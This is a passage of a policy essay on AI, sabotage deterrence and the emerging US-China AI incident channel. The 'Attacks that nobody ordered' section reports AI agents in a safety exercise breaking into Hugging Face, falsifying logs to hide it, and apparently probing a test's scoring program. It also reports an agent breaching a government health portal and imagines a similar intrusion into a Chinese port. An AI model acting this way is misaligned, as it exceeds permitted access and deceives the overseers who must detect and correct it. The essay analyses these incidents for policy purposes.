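The war with Iran provides some evidence about the physical side of the argument. In March 2026 Amazon confirmed that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The company reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. It advised customers in the region to move their work elsewhere.

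Data centres are hard to defend because they are large, cannot move, and have much of their cooling and electrical equipment in the open. A drone that costs far less than a single rack of AI chips can shut down thousands of chips. But customers who kept copies of their data in another region could continue operating, which supports Frelinger and Mueller's case for resilience.

These strikes are weak evidence of whether China and the United States would dare to do the same to each other. Iran was already at war, and it hit buildings in neighbouring countries that have no nuclear weapons. To carry out MAIM's threat, Beijing would have to attack a site in Texas or Virginia, probably in peacetime. In June 2025, Ukraine destroyed bombers deep inside Russia with drones smuggled in by lorry, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But that attack came more than three years into a war, when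 Russia had few unused ways to retaliate short of nuclear weapons. A first strike between two countries at peace would be a much greater escalation.

### Why better security weakens the threat

Hacking seems a safer form of sabotage than bombing, because it kills fewer people and the attacker can deny it. But many of the measures that would keep spies from stealing a model would also keep saboteurs out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence through the threat of sabotage would depend on ballistic missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. In *AI 2027*, an American cyberattack fails because China's isolated computing zone withstands it, and the two countries then begin moving their military forces.

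Defenses against theft only partly protect against sabotage, since limits on outgoing data don't hinder saboteurs. Even a site at SL5 needs electricity and cooling water, often from ordinary utilities like those that Volt Typhoon entered. Cutting the power would stop the chips, but developers regularly save copies of a model during training and could resume from the last one when the power came back. An attacker who can reach only the power supply therefore delays training by days or weeks.

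Theft may even make sabotage less likely. A state that can copy its rival's best model every few months never falls far behind, so it has less reason to risk a war. If the rival then stops the theft, that state may lose the race for good, and it also loses its easiest means of sabotage. By this reasoning, the most dangerous period would be the months in which a company moves from SL3 to SL5 and the state stealing its models can see that it will soon lose access.

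Leaving the weights poorly protected would still be a mistake. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and a state that steals a model can lose it to someone else. Nobody could set protection precisely enough to stop terrorists but let a superpower's spies through, because RAND's experts could not agree on what each security level would stop. An American president is also unlikely to tell a company to leave its models open to Chinese intelligence. Security will probably improve wherever companies can afford it, which will weaken the threat of sabotage by hacking.

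### Attacks that nobody ordered

In these scenarios somebody decides to attack, but several incidents in 2026 happened without such a decision. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. It also reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

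OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the break-in to 11 to 13 July. The company learned that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, an aim that no outside investigator would have guessed from the damage.

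Suppose a similar agent gets into the scheduling system of a Chinese port while the Chinese navy is blockading Taiwan. Investigators trace the traffic to an American company's servers. They find hundreds of programs working together and false entries in the logs, both of which they would also expect from an American military operation. They know the same company supplies the Pentagon. Washington denies involvement, but it would do so whether or not it was responsible.

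Such evidence barely distinguishes an accident from an attack, so the investigators will rely on what they already expected. In a quiet year they might assume that nine in ten such intrusions are accidents and wait for an explanation, but during a blockade they might assume that only one in ten are. If the company took a week to recognise its own agents, as OpenAI did in July, American officials could not settle the matter even by telling the truth. Chinese commanders might not wait that long if they thought the port was the first of many targets. They might also wonder whether other unexplained failures, such as a fleet of stalled lorries, were part of the same attack.

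Neither of the known cases, which hit an American company and the government of an allied country, brought a military response. The United States has also known about Volt Typhoon's access for years without going to war over it, which suggests that an intrusion that breaks nothing would seldom start a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly. But he says there are still few concrete scenarios of how they could start or escalate a war, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). The danger of war is greatest if an agent disables something people depend on while armed forces already face each other.

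Once such accidents are familiar, governments could also order an attack and blame it on a runaway agent. That possibility will make it harder for a state to convince others when its agent really has acted without orders.

### Chen Yixin's warning about American models

Chinese officials already suspect that American models will be used against their country. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in the journal of the country's internet regulator that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find large numbers of flaws and link them into complete attacks, and that this seriously threatened China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that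 anyone had used either model against China.

The warning is partly political. The first of Chen's six risks was that rumours and hostile content made with AI could threaten China's political system. He also attacked export controls and closed models, in line with China's promotion of its own open models. He left out China's own use of AI in hacking. Martin points out that the article appeared days after Anthropic's report on the Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search for new flaws.

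Western agencies agree with much of the technical claim. In June the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that leading AI models could change hacking within months. By mid-September reports of software flaws had reached record levels, without a matching rise in attacks.

A security service that expects American AI to attack its infrastructure will be quicker to mistake an accident for an attack. But Chinese officials also consider the risk of accidents. The day after Chen's article was published, China's internet regulator released a new version of its AI guidance, which lists loss of control among the core risks.

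### The US-China incident channel

Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. The idea dated from a 2023 summit in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) recounts that American officials had high hopes for the first talks, held in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

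The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements of September 25 and 26. The statements are nearly identical, except that the White House uses the term "SI" and Beijing uses "AI". Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither defines what counts as an incident.

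Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said in September that he wanted shared procedures for runaway agents and non-state attackers, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in. Blaming management may be reasonable within the United States, but Beijing could use the same argument to hold Washington responsible for AI systems that American companies fail to control.

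On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

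After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said something similar, that AI must always remain under human control, but did not mention military decisions. Even a firm promise of this kind would not cover a company's AI agent that escaped from a test, because nobody would have launched a military operation.

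By early December neither government had announced that the channel was working, and relations over technology had worsened. The United States had tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and on 4 December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", Anews reported. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Experts who spoke to VOA expect a modest arrangement. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, thinks a likely reason for an alert is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven attack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson,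 also of the Brookings Institution, says news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

An alert can contain only what the company knows. In July, the US government could not have warned anyone about OpenAI's agents until OpenAI had identified them, so a foreign victim would have had to call the US government first. The official who answered would need the authority to make American companies check their systems immediately and stop any agent that might be responsible.

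A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel run by technical staff might be easier to keep open, since they would discuss server logs instead of blame. But those logs could also reveal how an unreleased model works. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful even when tensions are high, but that its survival will depend on how both sides protect such sensitive information.
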